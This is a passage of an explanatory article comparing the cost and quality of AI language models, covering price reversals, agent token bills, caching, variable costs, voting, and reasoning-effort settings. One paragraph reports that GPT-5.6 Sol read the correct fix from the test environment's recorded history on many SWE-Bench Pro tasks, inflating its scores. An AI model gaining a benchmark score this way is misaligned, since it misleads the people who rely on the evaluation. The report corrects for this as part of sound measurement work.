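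Averaged over the eight tasks, the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 82.5%, and 20 runs of a task cost less than 25 cents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 78% for 3 cents. The difference is about seven of each model's 160 answers, which could easily be chance. The cheapest models did clearly worse, at 58% to 60%. The setup may also have lowered the more expensive models' scores, because Belotti and colleagues cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning.

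The type of model that gives the best value also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025 in three groups: lightweight models (less than $1 per million tokens), large general-purpose models, and reasoning models. The table gives the lowest cost-of-pass in each group, capped at the human expert's fee.

| Test | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
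| Two-digit addition | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.001 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | $0.007 | $0.006 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Lightweight models were by far the cheapest for addition, which all the models could do. Reasoning models were the cheapest for competition maths, despite their higher prices, because they solved many more problems. Erol and colleagues conclude that large models were the most cost-effective for knowledge-based tasks. That holds for BBQ, but on GPQA Diamond two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, had the lowest costs.

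A higher price did not guarantee better value within a group either. On addition, o1 cost about 17 times as much per correct answer as o3-mini. The gap was smaller on harder tests, but o3-mini was cheaper on all of them except GPQA Diamond, where o1 was 11 cents cheaper. These models are now old, so the dollar figures are only of historical interest.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Cost | Quality | Result |
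|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and Razniewski | 20 | Listed output price | Recall and precision of facts | Correlation of 0.69 |
| Lelièvre and colleagues | 97 | Listed input price | Exam score | Spread of about 20 points near any price |
| Fu and colleagues | 32 | Cost per task | Quality of circuits | Poor correlation |
| Rua and colleagues, heavy programs | 13 | Cost per attempt | Speed of correct code | Correlation of 0.81 |
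| Rua and colleagues, LeetCode | 13 | Cost per attempt | Speed of correct code | No significant relation |
| Belotti and colleagues | 23 | Cost of 20 runs | Accuracy | 78% for $0.03, 82.5% for under $0.25 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of prices in each sample. Suppose that the relation between price and quality is the same everywhere, but a study covers only part of the price range, so that the standard deviation of log price is k times what it is in the whole market. The correlation then changes from r to

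r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

If the correlation between price and quality is 0.69 across the whole market, it drops to 0.43 in a sample with half the spread in prices and to 0.23 in one with a quarter of the spread. The share of pairs in which the more expensive model is also the better one drops from 74% to 64% and then to 57%. Two studies can therefore report very different correlations without contradicting each other if their samples differ in price spread.

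In the PerfArena sample, price was useful for choosing between cheap and expensive models, but not for choosing among the expensive ones. Seven of the 13 models have a listed price of $10 or more per million output tokens. Among these, the more expensive model was correct more often in only 8 of 19 pairs on the LeetCode problems and 7 of 16 on the heavy programs, again leaving out ties. That is no better than chance, and it remains so if Astra's price is put back to $50.

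Tests that are too easy have a similar effect, because they leave quality scores so close together that even a real advantage is hard to detect. Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the LeetCode problems, but only seven did so on the heavy programs. Code speed also varied less on LeetCode, where the slowest model's programs took 1.6 times as long as Astra's, compared with 3.6 times on the heavy programs.

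This is one reason Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index. In June, it swapped in harder tests that separate the leading models better. Between July and September, further changes lowered the score of Claude Opus 5 from 61 to 51 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 47, which widened the gap between them from two points to four. A buyer who looked at the July scores might have thought the two models were nearly equal.

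Random error in the scores also weakens the correlation, by an amount that depends on the study. In *Beyond Questions*, scores typically varied by about 0.01 from run to run, while the models differed from one another by about 0.1. Noise of that size hardly affects the overall correlation, so it can't explain why price is such an imperfect guide to quality, but it makes the order of models with similar scores uncertain. When Giordano and Razniewski tested each model against the next one in the ranking, the 20 models fell into only nine distinguishable tiers. The second tier contains four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

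Small differences on the Intelligence Index deserve similar caution. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a test of 40 hard problems counts for 10% of the total. With so few problems, a model's score on that test could be off by as much as 15 points either way, which would move the index by 1.5 points. The margin is smaller for a comparison between two models, because both attempt the same problems, but a one-point lead still doesn't mean much.

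Most samples also mix old and new models. The best score available on the teachers' exam for 10 cents per million input tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% in November 2024 and 82% in June 2025. Claude 3 Opus, the best model of April 2024, scored 76% and cost 150 times as much. Putting all these models on one chart makes price seem to matter less than it did to anyone choosing between models on a particular day.

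The hardware study has the same problem on a smaller scale: GPT-5.4-Pro scored slightly higher than the older GPT-5-Pro at less than half the cost. But GPT-5 scored 17.5 points lower on the hardware tasks than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older. The fairest comparison would include only models on sale on the same date, at that day's prices.

The correlation also depends on how price is measured. On the heavy programs, it is 0.81 using the actual cost per attempt but about 0.59 using listed output prices. One cause is GLM-5.3 Flash, which has a low listed price but used so many tokens that it cost more per attempt than every model except GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its correct programs were fast, which is unusual for its listed price but typical for its cost per attempt.

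If quality means correctness, listed price instead tracks it better than cost per attempt does. The more expensive model was correct more often in 76% of pairs when ranked by listed price, but in only 66% when ranked by cost per attempt. GLM-5.3 Flash solved only 31% of the heavy programs, the lowest share of any model. Neither measure of cost consistently tracks quality better than the other. Studies that use only listed input prices, such as the one by Lelièvre and colleagues, leave out the cost of reasoning tokens and so make reasoning models look cheaper than they are.

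Companies have good reason to withdraw a model, or cut its price, when another is both cheaper and better. The more often they do this, the more closely price tracks quality among the models still on sale. On the heavy programs in PerfArena, eight of the 13 models are dominated on listed price and success rate. Among the other five (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), each more expensive model has a higher success rate. If only those five were on sale, price would rank the models perfectly by success rate, even though no model had improved.

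None of these studies measures how often companies withdraw models that another model beats on both price and quality, but many stay on sale. Fu and colleagues included only OpenAI models that the company had not retired, and one of these, GPT-5-Pro, cost 26 times as much as a better model.

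## Why the price per token misstates the price of a task

Models differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same task, so the model with the lower listed price often costs more. The May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen et al.) compared eight models in pairs on 12 sets of tasks, covering mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. In 106 of the 336 comparisons (32%), the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has a listed price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

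### Which models cause the reversals

The March version of the paper had nine sets of tasks, none of them for agents, and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). Chen and colleagues published the cost of every model on every set, and those figures show that the reversals are very unevenly spread:

| March version | Comparisons | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that include Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 25 | 40% |
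| Two pairs with nearly equal listed prices | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| All other pairs | 171 | 14 | 8% |

Haiku was the only model that ran without extended reasoning, so it used far fewer tokens than the rest. It also accounts for the most extreme reversal: Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.47 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Haiku cost $7.84, a 28-fold difference, although Haiku has the higher listed price. Without Haiku, the largest gap is about ninefold, on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.68 there and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.23, although Opus's listed price is more than twice as high.

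The two pairs with nearly equal listed prices are GPT-5.2 ($15.75) with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00), and Kimi K2.5 ($3.60) with Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50). In every other pair, one listed price is at least 50% higher than the other, and the model with the lower listed price cost more to run only 8% of the time. When reasoning models answer single questions, a large gap in listed price is therefore a fairly good guide to which model will cost more, but not to how much more.

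Chen and colleagues compared costs but not answer quality, so a reversal doesn't show that the buyer got a bad deal. The costlier run may have given the better answer, and Haiku may have cost less because it got more questions wrong. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) adds that each model ran at only one reasoning setting, and a different setting could change the cost ranking.

### Reasoning tokens

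When output makes up most of the bill, the model with the lower rate costs more if it uses enough extra tokens to cancel its discount:

tokens of cheaper model / tokens of dearer model > rate of dearer model / rate of cheaper model

Chen and colleagues give the example of a lottery probability problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, or 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335 at $3 per million, or 3.7 cents. Flash's rate was 4.7 times lower, but it used 12 times as many tokens, so it cost about two and a half times as much. Both models got the right answer, and their visible solutions were almost the same length (562 and 586 tokens). The remaining tokens, 461 for GPT-5.2 and 11,749 for Flash, were reasoning.

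This problem isn't typical of the competition. Over all 60 AIME problems, Flash cost $3.13, about half of GPT-5.2's $6.19. Flash was also cheaper on four of the other eight sets of tasks. Its total was higher ($643 against $527) because of MMLU-Pro and a programming test, where it cost $382 and GPT-5.2 cost $86. Either model could be much cheaper for a buyer, depending on the mix of work.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the March bills as if reasoning tokens were free. The number of reversals fell from 55 to 16, and Kendall's tau between listed price and task cost rose from 0.563 to 0.873. Most reversals therefore come from reasoning tokens, and few from the length of the prompt or the visible answer. Because the recalculation changed only the accounting, it doesn't show what would happen if the models couldn't reason, which would change their answers and often make them worse.

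For the May version, Chen and colleagues split each cost difference among its causes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It changes one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. The lottery problem can illustrate this with just two factors, the rate and the number of tokens. If we start from GPT-5.2's bill and move to Flash's, changing the rate first saves 1.1 cents, and the extra tokens then add 3.4 cents. Changing the tokens first adds 15.8 cents, and the lower rate then saves 13.6. On average, the tokens add 9.6 cents and the rate saves 7.3, so Flash's bill is 2.3 cents higher.

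Across the study, the price per token misstated the price of a task mainly because models differed in how many reasoning tokens they used and how many turns they took as agents. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

### Turns and re-read context

An agent works through a task in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each turn is a new request, and the software usually sends the whole history along with it. If the first request has S tokens and each turn adds a tokens to the history, the total input over T turns is

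T × S + a × T(T − 1)/2

Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000 to the next request, including 500 written by the model. Twenty turns then use a total of 580,000 input tokens, and forty use 1.96 million, more than three times as many.

Caching softens this, because most of the history is billed at the lower cached rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI took 90% off the input rate for reading from the cache and added 25% for writing to it. At the rates for GPT-6 Astra at the time ($10 for input and $50 for output), the example would cost:

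| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | $0.60 | $1.10 |
| Old input, read from the cache | $0.53 | $1.87 |
| Output | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total with caching | $1.63 | $3.97 |
| Total without caching | $6.30 | $20.60 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by four-fifths, but re-reading old input is the largest part of the remaining cost, even at a tenth of the normal rate per token.

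The rate for cached input can therefore matter more than the listed price, and the two don't always change by the same proportion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it lowered the listed rates by 20% but the cached rate by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40, according to Artificial Analysis. That would cut the cost of re-reading in the 40-turn example from $1.87 to $0.75. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a similar gap at Anthropic, where Claude Opus 5 costs 25% more than Opus 5.5 for input and output but 2.5 times as much for cached input.

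Studies of real agents disagree about which part of the bill is largest:

- In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs in open-source software. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading from the cache cost the most at every stage of the work.
- Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on similar bugs. Output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost.
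- Tessl, a software company, found that a task cost $1.05 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, of which 72 cents went on input that was not in the cache.

The differences come from the providers' rates, how often the history is still in the cache, and how much text each model generates. A method that saves a lot for one agent may therefore save little for another.

Two models with the same price per token can have very different prices per task if one takes more turns. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had identical rates, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. At $50 per million, the extra 51,000 tokens account for $2.55 of the $4.37 difference, and input probably accounts for most of the rest. On one of the tests in the index, a set of office tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable took 60.

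Bai and colleagues found similar differences among eight models on 500 bugs. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 bugs that every model fixed, so it can't be due to some models continuing to work on bugs after others had stopped without a fix. The models that used many tokens opened and edited more files, and around half of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

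Differences in token use can outweigh a large discount per token. Tessl compared models on reviewing ten proposed changes to its own software, and three models with cheaper tokens than GPT-5.6 Terra cost more per review. On one change, a model priced at just over a third of Terra's rate per token produced a bill 2.8 times as high, which implies that it used roughly eight times as many tokens. The test was small, but it used real work and the same software for each model.

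Low token use can also make a cheap model cheaper than its listed price suggests. GPT-6.2 Sol's listed price is 20% of GPT-6 Astra's, but it cost about 15% as much per task and scored similarly.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, but fewer output tokens don't guarantee a lower bill for an agent. In the robot study, switching to a different harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) cut the stronger models' output tokens by 7% to 10% but raised their input tokens by 10% to 19%, and their costs rose by up to 7%. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of adding the same software feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses.

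### Why a shorter history can cost more

Deleting old material from the history may not save money, because a cache normally works only up to the first change in the prompt. The provider has to process everything after the deletion again.

Suppose a history of 40,000 tokens is in the cache and the software deletes the first 5,000. At the September rates for GPT-6 Astra, reading the full history would have cost 4 cents, while writing the remaining 35,000 tokens to the cache again costs 44 cents. The shorter history saves half a cent per turn, so the deletion pays for itself only after about 80 more turns.

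In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on simulated science experiments and calculated the computation needed to process them with and without the model's earlier reasoning in the history. Dropping the reasoning took 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it if the server could reuse everything the model had written, but only 0.34 times as much if the server reused nothing. In another set of runs, keeping only the latest five blocks of reasoning took about four times as much computation as keeping them all, because each deletion forced the server to process the later history again.

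These are computing costs, and a buyer's bill depends on how the provider prices them. Deleting reasoning can also change what the agent does next. When Wisznia and colleagues reran four models on a question-answering test with their earlier reasoning deleted, the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points.

Using software to shorten tool results can also raise the cost of a task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a case in which removing 38.4% of their tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

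### Failed runs

Buyers also pay for an agent's failures, which often cost more than its successes. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 bugs that every model fixed with the 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens per unfixed bug, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. The unfixed bugs were presumably harder, which explains some of the difference. Bai and colleagues suggest that models also keep searching and retrying because they can't reliably recognise a hopeless task.

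If a successful run costs s and a failed one f, the cost-of-pass at a success rate of p becomes

s + f × (1 − p)/p

If a successful run costs $2 and a failed run costs $4, the average cost per success, including the failed runs, is $3 at an 80% success rate and $6 at a 50% success rate. A buyer who looked only at the successful runs would see $2 in both cases.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

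The same model can cost very different amounts to run on the same question. In the March version, Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems, with identical prompts. The table shows how much the number of reasoning tokens varied between runs of the same problem. The middle column is the standard deviation as a share of the mean, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Typical variation | Largest ratio between two runs |
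|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 2.0 |

A model chooses each token partly at random, so two runs of the same task soon diverge. One may reach the solution almost at once, while another follows a wrong approach for thousands of tokens before starting again. The repeat runs took place on different days from the originals, so changes to the providers' systems could also have added to the variation.

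This randomness matters much less for a large workload. If runs are independent, the relative variation in total cost shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With GPT-5 Mini's 38% variation per run, the total cost of 1,000 runs of similar questions would vary by only about 1.2%. Random variation therefore can't explain the larger price reversals, which come from totals over hundreds or thousands of questions.

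The cost of a smaller workload can depend heavily on a few expensive questions. Moon gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, once each. The median cost per problem was 10.5 cents, but one problem cost $1.99, or 31% of the total.

The cost of a question is also hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues used the model's average cost as the prediction for every question, they were off by 3.98 cents on average. Accounting for prompt length reduced the error only to 3.94 cents. Using the costs of the five most similar earlier questions reduced it to 3.06 cents, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro even this method explained less than 1% of the variation in cost.

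With agents, the randomness in each turn carries over into later ones. Bai and colleagues did four runs on each bug, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Smékal found that repeated runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs are lognormal, the most expensive of four runs should then cost about exp(2.06 × ln 1.34) = 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which roughly matches Bai and colleagues' result.

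Neither the agents' own estimates nor human experts' ratings reliably predict what a task will cost. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their token use before starting, the estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Experts had rated how long each bug would take a programmer to fix, but 6.7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

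A trial run gives a better estimate of what a task will cost. Smékal ran each of five bugs with several descriptions, from a full specification to a short account of the problem. The short account raised the cost by 30% on average and by 115% for one bug. One 11-cent trial run on a new bug predicted its cost under the other descriptions and reasoning settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. To cover the actual cost in 90% of cases, a buyer would have to budget 1.9 times the prediction.

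Forecasts can also improve while the agent is working, because the length of the history so far affects the cost of every later turn. *TokenCast* (2026) uses this to update its estimate during the run. Across four benchmarks and six models, its average error was 14.5% lower than the best alternative's.

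## Whether more reasoning by the same model improves its answers

Buyers can also spend more on an answer without changing models, by having the model reason for longer or by having it answer the same question several times and choosing one answer with a checker or a majority vote. Each method helps on some tasks, but on others the extra spending doesn't improve the answers (*saturation*) or makes them worse (*harm*).

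### Several attempts and a checker

In *best-of-n* sampling, a model makes n attempts and a checker picks the best one. If each attempt is right with probability p, the attempts are independent and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of getting a right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that is right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts. Running all five costs five times as much as running one. If the software stops at the first success, it needs 2.8 attempts on average, and the cost-of-pass is the same as for single attempts. However, a buyer who can't see the attempts may be paying for unnecessary ones.

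Checkers do make mistakes. Suppose that one accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, 81% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where that chance is 5%, only 34% are. More attempts on such a problem make the buyer more likely to get an accepted answer, but most accepted answers are wrong.

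A cheap first attempt can be worthwhile when there is a reliable checker. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs on 113 programming tasks to calculate the effect of one retry at different effort settings. The retry happens only if the first attempt fails the tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high twice |
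|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Luna at low effort is so weak on these tasks that a second low-effort attempt is nearly useless. Retrying at low effort costs about $1.04 per success, compared with 54 cents for retrying at extra-high effort. For Sol, starting at extra-high effort instead of low solves another 3.1% of tasks and costs $2.25 more per task, or about $73 for each extra success.

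### Majority voting

Many questions have no cheap checker. The software can then ask the same question several times and return the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. For a question with two possible answers and five independent votes, the majority is right with probability

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) + 10p^3(1 − p)^2

Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model costs five times as much as a single answer and strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes results worse on questions where the model is usually wrong.

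Voting can lower a model's score even when its average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five answers raises accuracy on the easier half to 99% but lowers it to 16% on the harder half, so the average falls to 58%.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, derive the accuracy above which voting helps. If a share w of the model's errors go to its most common wrong answer, the threshold is

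w / (1 + w)

When every error is the same wrong answer, w is 1 and the threshold is 50%. When the most common wrong answer accounts for only a quarter of errors, the threshold is 20%. Voting should therefore work better on questions where the wrong answers vary widely, such as calculations, than on questions with a single tempting wrong answer.

Even where voting helps, its benefit has a limit, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth only

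n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, five votes are worth 2.8 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of votes is worth more than five, though each costs as much as the first.

In a method called debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with plain voting, in which the copies answer separately and the most common answer wins. When both methods had the same limit on tokens read and written, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons. Reading the other answers took up tokens that a copy could have used for its own reasoning.

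### Scores at different effort settings

Most buyers control how much a model reasons through the effort setting. The table shows results for OpenAI's former flagship, taken from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. These results are from a newer version of the Intelligence Index than the one Artificial Analysis used in September.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
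|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra-high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium takes about 0.9 million extra tokens per point gained, while going from high to max takes about 14 million. The average task costs $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, it found that every effort level was on the frontier for score and cost. On the newer index, extra-high effort uses 26% more tokens than high for the same rounded score.

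How much effort helps depends on the task. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, in percent:

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
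| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (fixing software) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Turning reasoning on makes a large difference in all four rows. Beyond low effort, only the Terminal-Bench score rises by more than a few points, and it peaks at high effort. Weaker models have more to gain. On GPQA Diamond, Luna rose from 81.8% at low effort to 90.0% at extra-high. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a test of word meanings, where the top reasoning setting added 7.3 points for the small GPT-5 Nano but only 0.6 for GPT-5.5.

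Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on the original SWE-Bench Pro came from models finding the answers. The test environment could expose the correct fix in the software's recorded history, and Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues corrected this by removing the history and restricting network access. The average gain across the eight models from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest then fell from 26 points to 8. The 8-point gain is still uncertain because the test had only 44 tasks. The scoring also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which puts high effort at a disadvantage.

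Some strong models still improve at the highest effort setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, found that moving from high to extra-high effort raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models by 1.9 to 11.5 points.

More reasoning effort can lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. Max effort probably cost less because better reasoning on each turn meant fewer turns. But more effort didn't always raise the score, which was 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at low effort. When the software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns, every setting scored at least 96.7%, and max effort cost the least.

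Turning reasoning off to save money can also raise the cost. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort.

### *The Price of Thinking*

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, August 2026) examines what a buyer gets by explicitly requesting high effort. It treats each combination of model, effort setting, prompt, output limit and price schedule as a separate contract. It mainly compares Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort requested to the same model with the setting left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, so both contracts should provide the same level, and the study doesn't measure the effect of raising effort.

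On 18 July, Moon ran both contracts five times on each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, with an output limit of 64,000 tokens. Moon registered the design, fixing the scoring rules and the statistical analysis before looking at the results. The total cost included wrong answers and calls that returned no answer. To estimate uncertainty, Moon resampled whole problems with all their calls, because five calls on one problem provide less information than single calls on five problems.

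| Contract | Correct | Cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort requested | 139 of 150 | 8.0¢ | 8.7¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, setting left out | 137 of 150 | 7.0¢ | 7.7¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, setting left out | 28 of 30 | 2.3¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Claude Fable 5, setting left out | 30 of 30 | 21.6¢ | 21.6¢ |

Requesting high effort cost 1.03 cents more per call, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 1.97 cents. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7. Each extra correct answer cost about 77 cents, nine times the average, if the true gain was 1.3 points, and about 22 cents if it was 4.7.

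The two contracts had the same documented effort level, so it is odd that their costs differed. The median costs were almost equal (4.2 and 4.1 cents), so the difference came mainly from a few expensive calls. On one problem, the high-effort contract returned wrong answers for as little as 0.06 cents and a correct one for 39 cents, while the other contract returned the same wrong answer five times at 0.06 cents each. Moon sent the high-effort request first in every pair, so a short-term change in Anthropic's service could also have affected the comparison.

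Default reasoning effort varies by model. The GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort and Fable 5 to high. Claude Opus 4.8 also defaults to high effort, but according to its documentation, extended reasoning is off unless the buyer turns it on. Comparisons at default settings can therefore mix differences between models with differences in effort.

In an earlier trial, Moon compared GPT-5.4 mini at low and high effort. The model solved four of five problems at each level, but a call cost 1.0 cents at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort. Five problems are far too few to show that the two levels are equally accurate.

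### Overthinking and saturation

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. *CoThink* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *The Price of a Second Thought*, compared an ordinary model with three reasoning models of the same size, 32 billion parameters. Extra reasoning helped little on the school maths test GSM8K, where the ordinary model scored 96% with 309 tokens per problem and QwQ, one of the reasoning models, scored 97.5% with 1,602. It helped far more on the much harder AIME 2024, where QwQ used 13 times as many tokens as the ordinary model and scored 80% instead of 16.7%.

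Even within AIME, the value of the reasoning varied by problem. Fan and colleagues compared the ordinary model with another of the three, a version of DeepSeek-R1:

- Both solved five of the 30 problems. On these, the ordinary model used 770 tokens on average and the reasoning model 4,774.
- Only the reasoning model solved another 16, usually because it went back and corrected a mistake.
- Neither solved the remaining nine.

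The models differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra tokens.

Fan and colleagues try to reduce wasted tokens by having the ordinary model write a short outline for the reasoning model to follow. This cut token use by 22.3% on average, and they report that accuracy stayed within 0.42% on average. The accuracy figure depends heavily on one result, where a weak score of 67% rose to 91%. Accuracy fell in six of the nine tests, and without that one result the average relative drop is about 5%.

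Retraining can remove much more. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to drop tokens that seemed to contribute little. Its average output on four maths tests fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The comparison probably favours the retrained model, because the tests cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so its answers must often have reached or nearly reached the limit.

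Current frontier models also use tokens without visibly improving their answers. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran Astra at medium and max effort on the same 100 ranking tasks. Max took 4.8 times as long, and its average score was 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At max, Astra wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that draft was as good as the final version. Its later changes put items in the right order no more often than random swaps would have.

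In particle physics, *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 against an expert's analysis. The model scored at most 11% at low effort, and averaged 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max. A run cost $34 at the default setting and $69 at max. The results can't be used to rank the top three settings, because each setting had only three runs and scores at the default alone ranged from 8% to 89%.

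Gains from more reasoning can also level off while scores are still very low. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asks questions that require close inspection of an image. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at extra-high effort, at nearly 100 times the cost. Claude Fable 5's score did not improve when its cost rose 31-fold. The models could reason at length but failed to get the necessary details from the image.

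Providers that bill by the token earn more when a model runs at high effort, and buyers rarely learn whether a cheaper setting would have worked. Sun and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can score lower at a higher reasoning setting by chance. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it lost eight tasks and gained five. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5.

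The best-known evidence of harm comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, who designed tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. One question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. These are the main results:

| Task | Worse with longer reasoning | Stable or better |
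|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant maths | Claude Opus 4 (from nearly 100% to 85–90%), DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI's o3, mostly stable |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 (from nearly 100% to about 80%) | o3 improved at higher effort settings, R1 was stable |
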